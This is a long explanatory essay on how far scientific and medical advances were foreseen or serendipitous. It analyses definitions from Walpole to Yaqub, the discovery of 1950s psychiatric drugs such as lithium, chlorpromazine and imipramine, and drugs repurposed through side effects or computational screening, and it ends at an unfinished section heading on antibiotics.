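# How often major scientific and medical advances were foreseen, and how often they came as a surprise

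## What it means for an advance to be foreseen

Some scientific and medical advances arrived much as their planners had described them. Others grew out of accidents, side effects or research done for another reason. Scholars have argued for most of a century over how common each kind is. The answer matters to research funding because a government that funds only work with a stated practical goal gives up any advances that come solely from other work. It also matters to arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), since some people infer from this history that progress driven by AI will have to rely on solutions nobody anticipated.

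Sorting advances into "planned" and "accidental" hides differences in how far they were foreseen. In 1839 Charles Goodyear, after years of trying to stop rubber from melting in summer, let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. It charred instead of melting, and from that he worked out vulcanisation, the heat treatment that made rubber commercially usable. Forty years later the chemist Constantin Fahlberg, employed on a broad study of the properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to the compound now sold as saccharin. The science-policy scholar Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, counts both as serendipity, here meaning an unexpected and valuable discovery that needs both a chance event and someone who recognises its worth. But anyone in the rubber trade in 1838 could have said what Goodyear's success would look like and what it would be good for, whereas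 Fahlberg was not looking for a sweetener.

### Four questions, and a fifth matter

An advance can be foreseen in one respect and surprising in another, so it helps to consider four things separately: the *aim* (what people sought), the *route* (how they got to the result), the *finding* (what they observed) and the *use* (what the result was finally good for). Each was foreseen if at least some people qualified to judge had described it in advance and on the record. Private hunches do not count, and Yaqub compares a researcher who reports one afterwards to a lottery winner who says she knew all along that she would win.

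In an invented example, a dairy laboratory wins a grant to find an additive that keeps milk fresh without refrigeration, and proposes to test plant extracts one after another. None of them preserves milk, but one leaves the glassware so slippery that nothing sticks to it. Ten years later, a hospital supplier coats catheters with that extract to keep bacteria from settling. The grant application stated both the aim, which was never achieved, and the route, which the laboratory followed exactly. Nobody had predicted the finding or its use on catheters. If instead one extract had preserved milk, but only because a technician left the samples on a sunny windowsill, the aim and the use would have been foreseen, but not the sunlight, which is the important part of both the route and the finding.

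Each case below ends with a judgement on these four questions.

One scientist may expect a discovery that surprises another. Carl Anderson discovered the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart, in 1932 with little guidance from theory. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found it at about the same time by working from Paul Dirac's equation, which predicted antimatter. Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* uses the case to illustrate a distinction that the historian Thomas Kuhn drew in 1962, between discoveries for which a field already has the concept and discoveries that surprise its researchers. The positron was the first kind for Blackett and Occhialini and the second for Anderson. Under the definition used here, it was foreseen because the prediction was on record. Yaqub would still call Anderson's discovery serendipitous, because he requires only that the observer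 didn't know of a prediction, so a discovery can be both foreseen and serendipitous.

A forecast can also be wrong about a fifth matter, timing, even when it is right about the other four. Peter Higgs and several others predicted the particle that now bears his name in 1964. Physicists very much expected to find it eventually, as Schindler notes, but nobody did until 2012–13, when the Large Hadron Collider at CERN reached enough energy to produce it. The imaginary dairy laboratory might have named its additive, method and market correctly but delivered the product in thirty years instead of the promised three, bankrupting anyone who had built a factory on the promise.

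Years can also pass between a finding and its use. Spencer Silver of 3M made the adhesive for the Post-it note in 1968, Arthur Fry thought of a sticky bookmark in 1973, and the notes went on sale in 1980 (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014, *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*).

### From Walpole to Merton

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word *serendipity* in a letter to the diplomat Horace Mann on 28 January 1754, after he found a link between the Medici and Capello families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms. He took the word from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, the old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity". One prince works out that a mule blind in the right eye has gone ahead of them, because the grass has been eaten only on the left side of the road, where it is worse. The Paris Review's *The Invention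 of Serendipity* (2016) reprints the letter at length.

Walpole strictly excluded finding a thing you are looking for from his definition of serendipity. That may be why he described his own discovery as only "almost" of this kind, since he boasted in the same letter of a knack for finding everything he wanted. His definition did not require a discovery to be useful. In *On Serendipity in Science*, the philosopher Copeland (2019) recalls a part of the tale that Walpole left out, in which the princes later meet a man who has lost a camel and solve his problem with what they had noticed on the road.

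The sociologist Robert Merton and the historian Elinor Barber, who wrote a history of the word "serendipity", found only 135 printed uses of it in the two centuries after Walpole's letter. Merton brought it into the social sciences in the 1940s. In 1948 he described a "serendipity pattern" in which a researcher comes upon an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one.

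Corneli and colleagues explain the three adjectives. The datum is unanticipated because it turns up as a by-product while the researcher is testing another hypothesis. It is anomalous because it conflicts with existing theory or established facts, and so needs explaining. It becomes strategic once the attempt to explain it points towards new theory. The first two adjectives describe the finding, and the third describes its use within science, so a new drug or material would not qualify unless somebody also learned something general from it. Merton also thought Walpole's ban on sought-for discoveries was too restrictive for science, and later writers have mostly followed him in relaxing it.

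### Types and mechanisms

In a popular 1989 book, the chemist Royston Roberts kept Walpole's rule that serendipity excludes finding what one was looking for. He used *pseudoserendipity* for accidents that give people a way to reach a goal they are already pursuing. The standard example is Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanized rubber.

Yaqub went through Merton's unpublished papers, collected 118 examples of supposed serendipity, and sorted them by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and what kind of problem the discovery solved. He named each of the four resulting types after a writer on the subject.

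In the Walpolian type, someone looking for one thing solves a different problem. Eduard Buchner wanted a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, and in 1897 he found that yeast extract containing no living cells still turned sugar into alcohol, which started the science of enzymes. In the Mertonian type, the search succeeds, but by an unexpected route, as Goodyear's did. In the Bushian type, named after the engineer Vannevar Bush, a researcher with no particular problem in mind happens on the answer to an existing one. Yaqub puts saccharin in this group. The Stephanian type, named after the economist Paula Stephan, covers solutions to problems the researcher learns of only later. In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that a dried film of cellulose nitrate held the fragments together. He later learned that flying glass caused injuries in car accidents, and safety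 glass followed.

Yaqub's four mechanisms concern how such a thing comes about:

- Theory-led: an expectation makes the odd result stand out. Judah Folkman had argued that tumours need to grow their own blood vessels, so when a fungus contaminated a dish of blood-vessel cells and stopped their growth, his team knew why it mattered.
- Observer-led: one person notices what others with the same opportunity miss. Many scientists had operated on the African frog whose skin makes the antimicrobial substance magainin, and only Michael Zasloff noticed it.
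- Error-borne: a slip varies something that a careful worker would have held constant. Researchers who irradiated bacteria with ultraviolet light under always the same lamp never learned that daylight changes how many survive. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco, who sometimes left their plates near a window, did.
- Network-emergent: the meaning comes from somebody else. Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein in his blood-group samples, and a haematology professor he visited suggested that it might be a channel in the cell membrane.

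Yaqub thinks every mechanism is necessary to a degree and none is likely to be enough alone. He checked whether particular mechanisms go with particular types and found no sign that they do (chi-squared 10.82, p = 0.28). This is weak evidence either way, because he required his examples only to be potentially plausible and did not verify them.

### Chance and wisdom

Copeland treats serendipity as a property of a whole process of discovery, in which chance and wisdom may meet several times, rather than of a single accident. She calls the relation between the outcome and the intentions behind the work "oblique", meaning that people's reasons for doing the work led to the outcome only indirectly. The chance can be social. Joseph Svirbely, who had studied scurvy under Charles King, happened to move to Albert Szent-Györgyi's laboratory in Hungary. His arrival led to tests on a chemical that Szent-Györgyi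 had already isolated and named hexuronic acid, which turned out to be vitamin C.

Serendipity differs from luck in requiring wisdom. Copeland (2023), in *Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science*, argues that philosophers long neglected serendipity because they separated how scientists come by ideas from how they justify them, and studied only justification. They left chance to psychologists and historians. Management scholars have shown more interest, and Busch (2022), reviewing their work in *Towards a theory of serendipity*, identifies agency, surprise and value as the necessary conditions for serendipity.

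A discovery's value becomes clear last, so people can call it serendipitous only in retrospect. Copeland gives the example of two researchers, Thomas and Kellner, who noticed at almost the same time that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy after doses of the enzyme papain. Both men were surprised and curious. Thomas eventually learned what papain does to ear cartilage, but Kellner's work took him elsewhere, and his case is a rare record of "serendipity lost". Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, see a publication bias here, since people tell these stories only when they end well. Estimates of how common serendipity is vary widely. Foresight is easier to check, because the evidence for it must predate the result.

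### One event under several labels

Most of these categories translate into the four questions, though not all of them fix an answer to every one.

| Category | Aim stated? | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walpole's serendipity | Not for this discovery | Open | No | Open |
| Merton's 1948 pattern | Yes, to test another hypothesis | Open | No | No |
| Roberts's pseudoserendipity; Yaqub's Mertonian type | Yes, and met | No | Usually not | Yes |
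| Yaqub's Walpolian type | Yes, for another problem | Open | No | No |
| Yaqub's Bushian type | No | None to foresee | No | No, but the need was known |
| Yaqub's Stephanian type | No | None to foresee | No | No, and nor was the need |

Copeland's account has no row of its own in the table because it fits nearly every row. An oblique outcome can differ from what was expected in its route, the finding or the use. Yaqub's mechanisms mostly explain why somebody noticed the finding, except for error, which changes the route.

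Scholars disagree about how to classify Goodyear's discovery. By Walpole's definition it was not serendipity, because Goodyear was looking for what he found. Roberts calls it pseudoserendipity. Yaqub calls it Mertonian, though it fits Merton's own definition poorly because the charred rubber was not a by-product of work on something else. Copeland counts it as true serendipity because Goodyear had no hypothesis about heating rubber when he was at the stove.

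That last claim is doubtful. Chest of Books' *Charles Goodyear* reproduces an early account that Goodyear was already testing the effect of heat when a specimen was carelessly allowed to touch the stove and "charred like leather". American Heritage's *Charles Goodyear* says he spilled the mixture, and quotes his inference that if he could stop the charring at the right moment, the rubber might lose its stickiness throughout. Linda Hall Library's *Charles Goodyear* qualifies the stove story with "supposedly" and adds that he needed five more years to perfect and patent the process. If the early account is right, Goodyear planned to test heat but did not expect the charring. So the aim and the use were foreseen, the route was partly foreseen, and the finding was not foreseen.

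Yaqub admits that the type he assigns to a discovery can depend on the period considered. Goodyear's discovery would be Bushian if one looked only at the moment at the stove. Yaqub also classifies some cases differently even though they have the same answers to the four questions. He puts Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina when trials revealed its other effect, in the Walpolian group, and minoxidil, a blood-pressure drug already in use when people noticed that it grew hair, in the Bushian one. Both drugs had a stated purpose, and nobody had described the finding or the later use in advance.

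Another disagreement is about where a discovery begins and ends. Some historians divide John Cade's work on lithium into the unexpected observation that it made guinea pigs lethargic and the deliberate trial of it in patients with mania. Copeland objects that the observation had no significance for psychiatry until the trial succeeded. If we ask separately whether the finding and its use were foreseen, we can treat the work as one discovery and still say which part was a surprise.

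### Directed and curiosity-driven research

Directed research is organised and funded to reach a stated practical aim, while curiosity-driven research follows whatever questions interest the investigators. This distinction concerns only the aim, but people arguing over science policy have often used it in place of all four questions.

Bush argued in 1945 that important discoveries often come from experiments with very different purposes, so governments should leave scientists free to choose their subjects. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi likewise held that nobody can plan science, while the physicist J. D. Bernal wanted research directed to social needs. Opposition to planning also came from industry. Irving Langmuir of General Electric was among those who used serendipity to argue against rigid research plans, according to American Scientist's 2004 review of Merton and Barber's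 book.

Yaqub thinks people are too quick to treat serendipity as an argument for undirected research. His Walpolian and Mertonian types both arise when somebody is pursuing a target, and if they are as common as the other two types, surprises give no special reason to fund undirected work. Directed work has also contributed to basic science. Sadi Carnot helped found thermodynamics while trying to improve steam engines. But Yaqub leaves defenders of undirected research a good reply. A few discoveries from undirected work might outweigh many from directed work, so counting discoveries settles little. He also sees a separate case for public money in the Walpolian type, because a firm that stumbles on something outside its business may be unable to exploit it even when a rival could.

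The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart in practice. Fahlberg had a broad remit, but a sugar-importing company had set up the programme he worked in, which makes his curiosity look more directed. Grant applications are the obvious record of researchers' aims, but applicants write what they think will win the money, which may differ from what they expect to find. Anyone who takes the applications at face value will count some results as surprises even though the applicants had privately hoped for them.

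## Psychiatric drugs of the 1950s and drugs whose uses were found through side effects

Before 1949 psychiatrists had very few treatments that acted on the core symptoms of severe mental illness. Sedatives made agitated patients easier to manage. Insulin comas seemed to help some people with schizophrenia but killed others. Lobotomy, in which surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes, often left patients apathetic. Electroconvulsive therapy did work for some severe illnesses. By 1960 there were drugs for mania (lithium), psychosis (chlorpromazine), depression (iproniazid and imipramine) and anxiety (meprobamate and chlordiazepoxide). Most of these drug families are still in use.

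### Six drugs

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that mania and depression came from a fault in how the body handles nitrogen. Ghaemi and Goodwin (2007), in *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology*, recount how he injected urine from psychiatric patients into guinea pigs, all of which died. He thought urea was the poison and went on to test uric acid, which he dissolved as lithium urate. The animals became calm, and further tests showed that the lithium was responsible. Cade took lithium himself before giving it to patients. The first patient improved markedly, then developed signs of poisoning and died after a year. Cade, who reported his findings in detail in 1949, gave the drug up as too toxic. Other researchers later ran the first randomised trials in psychiatry, which showed that lithium was effective at a safe dose.

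Cade's nitrogen theory was wrong, but it gave him a reason to inject the guinea pigs with that particular lithium salt. The popular version, which Psychiatric News takes from the historian Edward Shorter, is that he gave them lithium "on a whim". The use of lithium in psychiatry wasn't entirely new either. The historian Schioldann cites another writer's point that the American physician Weir Mitchell had recommended lithium bromide for various psychiatric conditions in the 1870s. Mitchell's recorded results were weak evidence about lithium, because bromide is itself a sedative.

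Chlorpromazine came out of a failed search for antimalarial drugs. Wartime shortages of quinine led chemists to look for a substitute. *Antipsychotic drugs at 75* (Lyman and McCutcheon, 2025) describes how Paul Charpentier's team at the French firm Rhône-Poulenc made derivatives of phenothiazine, a chemical from the dye industry. They found no malaria drug, but some of the compounds were good antihistamines. Henri Laborit, a navy surgeon, was mixing such drugs into a "lytic cocktail" to protect surgical patients from shock. When he added a newer compound, 4560-RP (chlorpromazine), his patients stayed conscious but lost interest in their surroundings. In February 1952 he and his colleagues wrote that they could foresee "certain indications for this drug in psychiatry". Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker then gave it on its own to psychiatric patients at the Sainte-Anne Hospital in Paris. Their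 first case, a 57-year-old labourer who had been assaulting strangers, recovered fully after three weeks.

Iproniazid was a treatment for tuberculosis. In 1952 doctors at Sea View Hospital on Staten Island, New York, saw patients who were taking it become livelier and more sociable, and want to go home. They took this for a side effect. Iproniazid also had more harmful effects than the related drug isoniazid, so most doctors stopped using it. A few psychiatrists tried it anyway, with little success. In one group of 11 patients, two improved somewhat. Interest revived when Charles Scott's team at the drug firm Warner-Lambert found that iproniazid protected mice from the immobility that another drug, reserpine, normally causes. Nathan Kline and two colleagues, who knew of this work, gave iproniazid to 17 severely withdrawn patients with schizophrenia and to seven of Kline's private patients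 with depression. In April 1957 they reported great improvement in 70%. Within a year more than 400,000 people with depression had taken the drug, although US regulators had authorised it only for tuberculosis. Its makers withdrew it from the US market in 1961 after reports of jaundice and kidney damage.

Imipramine reached psychiatry because other firms wanted their own chlorpromazine. Geigy, in Basel, had some related compounds that had already failed in other uses. According to *The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), Roland Kuhn, a psychiatrist at a clinic near Lake Constance, asked Geigy for a compound to test on patients with psychosis and received imipramine, then coded G-22355. It failed as an antipsychotic, and some patients who had previously taken chlorpromazine became agitated. But three patients with psychotic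 depression improved markedly within weeks. Kuhn told Geigy in February 1956 that the compound might be an antidepressant, gave it to 37 more depressed patients, and presented the results to about a dozen people in Zurich in September 1957.

Meprobamate came out of research on making penicillin. In Britain in the mid-1940s, Frank Berger was looking for a chemical to kill the bacteria that break penicillin down. He tested one candidate, mephenesin, for toxicity in mice, and the mice went limp and became calm without losing consciousness. Mephenesin wore off too quickly to be much use for treating anxiety. Berger moved to the United States, where he and the chemist Bernard Ludwig looked for a longer-lasting related compound and made meprobamate in 1950. It calmed aggressive monkeys but left them alert. In 1955, two doctors reported good results in anxious patients, though without the controls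 a modern trial would have. The drug went on sale that year as Miltown.

Meprobamate's commercial success led Hoffmann-La Roche to ask the chemist Leo Sternbach for a competing drug. Sternbach returned to a family of compounds he had studied in Kraków in the 1930s, when he was working on dyes, and made about 40 variants, none of which calmed animals. In 1957 a colleague clearing out the laboratory found one more that nobody had tested. The pharmacologist Lowell Randall gave it to mice and cats and found that it relaxed and calmed them better than meprobamate did. Sternbach worked out afterwards that the last step of the synthesis had rearranged the molecule into a different ring structure, the benzodiazepine, which explained why the other variants had not worked. Roche launched the compound, chlordiazepoxide, as Librium in 1960, after clinical trials in anxious patients.

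### Why the discoveries came from patients

A company looking for an antibiotic could test compounds on bacteria in a dish. Psychiatry had no equivalent test, because nobody knew which chemical process in the brain to correct, and nobody could recognise delusions or despair in mice.

Researchers got their first clues to mechanism from the drugs themselves. Reserpine, a compound from Indian snakeroot that psychiatrists had tried against psychosis, makes people stiff and slow. In the late 1950s the Swedish pharmacologist Arvid Carlsson found that L-dopa, from which the body makes dopamine, reverses these effects, and his work led scientists to recognize dopamine as a chemical messenger in the brain. Laboratory studies did not show until the mid-1970s that antipsychotics work in proportion to how strongly they bind to one type of dopamine receptor. Theories of depression also came after the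 drugs. Pharmacologists asked what iproniazid and imipramine did to serotonin and noradrenaline, and proposed that depressed people were short of one or the other.

Useful animal tests also depended on earlier drugs. Kline based his trial of iproniazid on experiments in mice dosed with reserpine. Paul Janssen, who ran a Belgian drug company, knew that heavy amphetamine users sometimes developed hallucinations and delusions like those of paranoid schizophrenia. He reasoned that a compound that blocked amphetamine's effects in animals might treat psychosis. His chemists worked through a family of compounds called butyrophenones until the 45th, haloperidol, blocked those effects far more strongly than chlorpromazine did. Psychiatrists in Liège then found that it calmed 18 psychotic patients within minutes.

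Without such tests, psychiatrists had to look for a drug's effects in patients on hospital wards. This could work because a psychiatrist who had seen the same patients every day for years could tell when one of them started talking again. The method works best when the effect is large and quick. It is poor at distinguishing a modest benefit from spontaneous recovery, which is common in depression, and Kuhn's 40 patients had no comparison group.

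### The dispute over serendipity

Psychiatry is popularly said to owe its drugs to luck. Barry Blackwell wrote in 1970 that most if not all of the important discoveries in biological psychiatry were serendipitous, and Donald Klein said the same in 2008 of all the large drug families. Klein also complained in Psychiatric News' *'Serendipity' Endangered in Psychiatric Research* (2008) that people who quote Louis Pasteur on chance and the prepared mind emphasize the preparation. Ghaemi and Goodwin make the broadest claim, that every fundamentally new departure began with clinical innovation rather than a research protocol. Haloperidol and chlordiazepoxide count against this claim, since both came out of company programmes looking for that kind of drug.

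In 1979, Dilip Jeste, Christian Gillin and Richard Wyatt rejected the popular account that the most important treatments in biological psychiatry were due to serendipity. A fair amount of evidence supports them. Cade was testing a theory, Laborit was looking for a more powerful calming drug, and Kuhn had asked for a psychiatric compound and was watching patients closely for psychiatric effects. But members of the same research team disagreed about chlorpromazine. Deniker attributed it to the synthesis of new compounds, while Jean Thuillier attributed it to chance. Writers on the benzodiazepines disagree in the same way.

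Baumeister and López-Muñoz tried to settle the matter with fixed criteria. In 2010 Baumeister, Hawkins and López-Muñoz, in *Toward standardized usage of the word serendipity in the historiography of psychopharmacology*, proposed an operational definition, meaning one that tells a researcher exactly what to check, and applied it to 18 discoveries. The 2012 paper treats a discovery as serendipitous if the investigator found something unexpected that they were not looking for. It then asks this separately about the first discovery, which is usually in animals, and about the discovery of the drug's benefit in patients. That gives four patterns:

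- Chance at both stages. In 1963 a French researcher was testing compounds against seizures and using valproic acid only to dissolve them. Every solution worked, whichever compound it contained. Doctors treating epilepsy with derivatives of the acid later saw that patients' moods became steadier too.
- Chance, then planning. The examples include imipramine, lithium, chlorpromazine and meprobamate.
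- Planning, then chance. Chemists developed barbiturates as sleeping drugs. In 1912 Alfred Hauptmann, kept awake by his patients' epileptic seizures, gave them phenobarbital and found that they had fewer seizures in the daytime as well.
- Planning at both stages, as with haloperidol. The 2012 paper also puts chlordiazepoxide here.

López-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that purely serendipitous discoveries are uncommon and that chance followed by planning is the usual pattern. This is partly because of how they count. A drug normally enters medical practice only after deliberate tests on patients, so they class even a complete surprise as mixed if a competent trial follows. They count Kuhn's first three recoveries as serendipity and the confirmation in 37 more patients as a separate, planned discovery. Copeland's objection to splitting Cade's work in two also applies here. The 2012 paper accepts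 that authors who treat the trials as a continuation of the first observation see only chance.

So Jeste and Blackwell could agree on nearly every event and still disagree about the label. The dispute matters less for foresight, because nobody had described imipramine as an antidepressant before Kuhn's patients improved, and his later planned trial doesn't change that. The classification of chlordiazepoxide has the opposite fault. Roche had foreseen the drug's use, but the classification leaves out the untested sample and the unplanned chemical rearrangement that produced the drug.

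### Newer antidepressants

The same approach gives a very different result for antidepressants from fluoxetine onwards. In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025) studied 20 of these drugs using the original papers, company documents and interviews with the discoverers. They found that 18 were the result of planning at both stages and that none was the result of chance at both.

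One exception is moclobemide. Chemists in Basel made it in 1972 as a possible drug for lowering blood fats. It failed at that, but tests in rats showed that it blocked monoamine oxidase, the enzyme iproniazid acts on. The other is the anaesthetic ketamine, along with its derivative esketamine. The 2025 study attributes the discovery of ketamine's antidepressant effect to improvements in people taking it as a street drug. That is debatable, because Ramon Trullas and Phil Skolnick had reported in 1990 that drugs blocking the same brain receptor as ketamine had antidepressant-like effects in mice, ten years before the first small trial in depressed patients.

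The figure of 18 out of 20 overstates how many independent planned discoveries there were. Escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image forms of citalopram, levomilnacipran is one of the two forms of milnacipran, and the body converts venlafaxine into desvenlafaxine. More importantly, most of the 18 act on serotonin, noradrenaline or dopamine, which researchers knew to target because of iproniazid and imipramine. López-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge this. They also warn that their evidence comes from the discoverers' own papers and memoirs, and scientists tend to describe their work afterwards as better planned than it was. And they looked only at drugs that succeeded. Plenty of planned psychiatric drugs fail. Iclepertin, for example, was designed to improve thinking in schizophrenia by strengthening glutamate signalling. It did well in mid-stage trials but failed in the final ones.

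Fluoxetine (Prozac) came from a deliberate search. Studies in the 1960s had found that imipramine stops nerve cells from taking serotonin back up. In 1971 a team at Eli Lilly that included Ray Fuller, David Wong and Bryan Molloy set out to make a drug that did only this, in the hope of avoiding imipramine's effects on the heart. They knew that some antihistamines, such as diphenhydramine, also blocked this kind of reuptake, so they made variants of them. In 1972 they found that fluoxetine was the most potent and selective of 55 compounds. Trials had shown by 1983 that it relieved depression with fewer side effects than the older drugs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in December 1987. Luck played little part beyond a well-timed lecture by Solomon Snyder on a way of studying isolated nerve endings. The forecast came true even though researchers still dispute the idea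 that depression comes from a shortage of serotonin.

Xanomeline-trospium was also engineered deliberately, but its new mechanism for treating psychosis was found through a side effect. Xanomeline stimulates two receptors for acetylcholine, another messenger in the brain, and researchers tested it in the 1990s as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Lyman and McCutcheon report that patients who had hallucinations and delusions began to have them less often. Severe stomach and bowel side effects stopped the drug's development. Two decades later another team combined it with trospium, which blocks the same kind of receptor but does not enter the brain. This removed much of the stomach and bowel trouble while keeping the psychiatric effect. The combination succeeded in three placebo-controlled trials in schizophrenia and became the first FDA-approved schizophrenia drug that does not act directly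 on dopamine receptors.

The table gives the judgements for this group.

| Drug | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Find a poison behind mania | No | No | Yes, in the 1870s, on weak evidence |
| Chlorpromazine | Calm surgical patients | Partly | No | Not before Laborit saw the effect |
| Iproniazid | Treat tuberculosis | No | No | No |
| Imipramine | Treat psychosis | No | No | No |
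| Meprobamate | Outlast mephenesin | Yes, after the surprise with mephenesin | Yes | Yes, by then |
| Chlordiazepoxide | Find a rival tranquilliser | No | The effect, but not the molecule | Yes |
| Fluoxetine | A safer antidepressant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xanomeline-trospium | Treat Alzheimer's, later psychosis | Only the addition of trospium | No | No |

### From side effect to new use

Side effects also revealed new uses for drugs outside psychiatry. Pfizer's chemists designed sildenafil in the 1980s to block an enzyme in the walls of blood vessels, hoping to treat high blood pressure and angina. The results were poor, and the company was close to dropping the drug when men in the trials reported erections. Ian Osterloh, who worked on sildenafil, later recalled that nobody at the time thought this was great news. Meanwhile, other researchers were showing that nitric oxide triggers erections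 through the same chemical pathway that sildenafil prolongs, which helped explain the side effect. Pfizer started trials for impotence in 1993. In one large trial, 69% of attempts at intercourse succeeded among men taking the drug, against 22% among those on placebo. The FDA approved sildenafil as Viagra in 1998. The drug eventually became a treatment for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs as well.

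Minoxidil followed a similar path with less theory behind it. The American firm Upjohn developed it for severe high blood pressure, and in early trials around 1970 patients grew hair on their faces, arms and backs, which was unwelcome, especially for women. Two dermatologists in Colorado, Guinter Kahn and Paul Grant, applied a solution of it to skin, and hair grew there. Upjohn ran controlled trials on balding men, and the FDA approved the lotion in 1988. Researchers still don't fully understand how it works. The demand for a baldness cure was already well known, so the use was obvious once somebody had seen the effect.

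One patient's report led doctors to discover that amantadine could treat Parkinson's disease. American doctors had been prescribing the drug since 1966 to prevent influenza. In 1968 a 58-year-old woman with Parkinson's told her neurologist, Robert Schwab, that her stiffness and tremor had eased while she was taking it against flu and had come back when she stopped. The return of her symptoms made coincidence less likely. Schwab's group in Boston gave the drug to 163 people with Parkinson's and reported in 1969 that about two thirds of them improved. Controlled trials confirmed a modest benefit. Most influenza A viruses have since become resistant to amantadine, so doctors now prescribe it mainly for Parkinson's.

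The West German firm Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe limb defects and other damage in more than 10,000 children before companies began withdrawing it in 1961. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a physician in Jerusalem, gave leftover tablets as a sleep aid to a man with a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. The inflammation subsided within days. Sheskin repeated the treatment in other patients, and the World Health Organization later sponsored a trial.

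Two lines of laboratory research then suggested further uses. In 1991 Gilla Kaplan's group at Rockefeller University found that thalidomide lowers levels of a molecule that drives inflammation, and the small company Celgene licensed the drug. In 1994 Robert D'Amato, working with Judah Folkman, showed that it stops new blood vessels from growing. Because of Folkman's theory that tumours need such vessels, Beth Wolmer pressed her husband's doctor, Bart Barlogie, to try thalidomide on her husband, who was dying of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It did not help him, but Barlogie then tried it in 84 other patients for whom standard treatment had failed, and about a third responded.

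Celgene's chemists made variants of thalidomide that were stronger in cell tests, and one of them, lenalidomide, became a standard treatment for myeloma after its approval for the disease in 2006. Nobody yet knew what either drug bound to. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Japan fixed thalidomide to tiny beads, washed cell extracts over them and found that a protein called cereblon stuck. Cereblon is part of the machinery that cells use to tag proteins for destruction. In 2014 two American groups showed that lenalidomide makes cereblon tag two proteins, Ikaros and Aiolos, that myeloma cells need to survive. Folkman's theory had led Wolmer to thalidomide because the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, but that effect was probably at most a small part of the benefit.

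After the discovery of cereblon, chemists could design the kinds of drugs that had previously been found by accident. They built iberdomide and mezigdomide to bind cereblon more tightly and destroy Ikaros and Aiolos more completely. Others attached cereblon-binding fragments to molecules that bind a chosen protein, so that the cell would destroy that protein instead. In these projects, chemists specify the target and expected effect in advance, as the Lilly team did with fluoxetine.

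### Looking for new uses on purpose

Finding new uses for existing drugs is now its own field, called repurposing. It is attractive because the drugs' safety records already exist. Some new uses are still found through side effects. The review *Psychotropic Medications for Non-Psychiatric Conditions* describes Vietnam veterans who took prazosin for enlarged prostates in the 2000s and found that they had fewer nightmares. Small trials supported this effect, but a trial in 304 veterans, published in 2018, found no benefit over placebo.

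In *Cardiovascular-CNS Comorbidity as a Means to Rationalize Serendipity in Drug Discovery*, Manev (2010) argued that pure serendipity is too rare to rely on, and discussed screening compounds for their effects on whole cells or animals instead. Researchers have also tried to automate what Schwab or Sheskin did by hand: noticing a side effect, comparing patients who take a drug with those who do not, and connecting the result to another disease.

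If two drugs for different diseases cause the same unusual side effects, they may be acting on the same protein. In 2008 Monica Campillos and colleagues at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory compared the side effects of 746 marketed drugs and found 261 pairs with similar side effects but different chemistry and uses. They tested 20 of the pairs in the laboratory and confirmed a shared target in 13. The method can identify proteins a drug binds to, but further work is needed to learn whether patients benefit.

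Patient records show what happens to people who take a drug, but those people differ from people who don't. In 2021, a Cleveland Clinic team studied insurance records from more than seven million Americans and found a 69% lower rate of Alzheimer's disease among those who used sildenafil. Men who ask for sildenafil, sold as Viagra, may be healthier than average. A year later, Rishi Desai and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people with the same lung condition who took either a drug in sildenafil's class or an alternative, and they found no such advantage. Records had also linked diabetes drugs of the semaglutide type to less dementia, but in November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide did not slow Alzheimer's in two large trials.

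Machine learning lets researchers combine many kinds of evidence and rank thousands of pairings of drugs and diseases. David Fajgenbaum's group at the University of Pennsylvania scored about 4,000 existing drugs as possible treatments for Castleman disease, a rare and often fatal immune disorder. Adalimumab, an arthritis drug, ranked highest. The group reported in 2025 that a patient who had been about to enter hospice care went into remission on it. As in Schwab's case, the evidence comes from one patient and has to be tested in a larger trial.

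Two other results from 2025 were not tested in patients. Researchers in San Francisco looked for drugs that reverse the changes in gene activity in the brain cells of people with Alzheimer's, then checked the candidates against 1.4 million patient records. They chose two cancer drugs, letrozole and irinotecan, which together improved memory in mice. The non-profit FutureHouse used Robin, a system of AI agents, to read the literature, propose experiments for human scientists to run, and interpret the data. Robin identified ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, based on tests on cells in a dish.

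If a drug near the top of a ranked list of candidates later works, its new use counts as foreseen, unlike minoxidil's. But an entry in nine-hundredth place is hardly a prediction, because a list that pairs every drug with every disease contains all future successes somewhere.

| Drug and new use | Original aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sildenafil, impotence | Angina and high blood pressure | No | No | No |
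| Minoxidil, baldness | High blood pressure | No | No | No, though the need was known |
| Amantadine, Parkinson's disease | Prevent influenza | No | No | No |
| Thalidomide, leprosy complication | Sedation | No | No | No |
| Thalidomide, myeloma | Sedation | Partly, from a theory that was mostly beside the point | Yes | Yes, before the trial |
| Iberdomide and mezigdomide, myeloma | Myeloma, through cereblon | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory | Yes |
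| Adalimumab, Castleman disease | Arthritis | Yes, by ranking existing drugs | Yes, in one patient | Yes, before treatment |

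## Antibiotics: chance observation and systematic search

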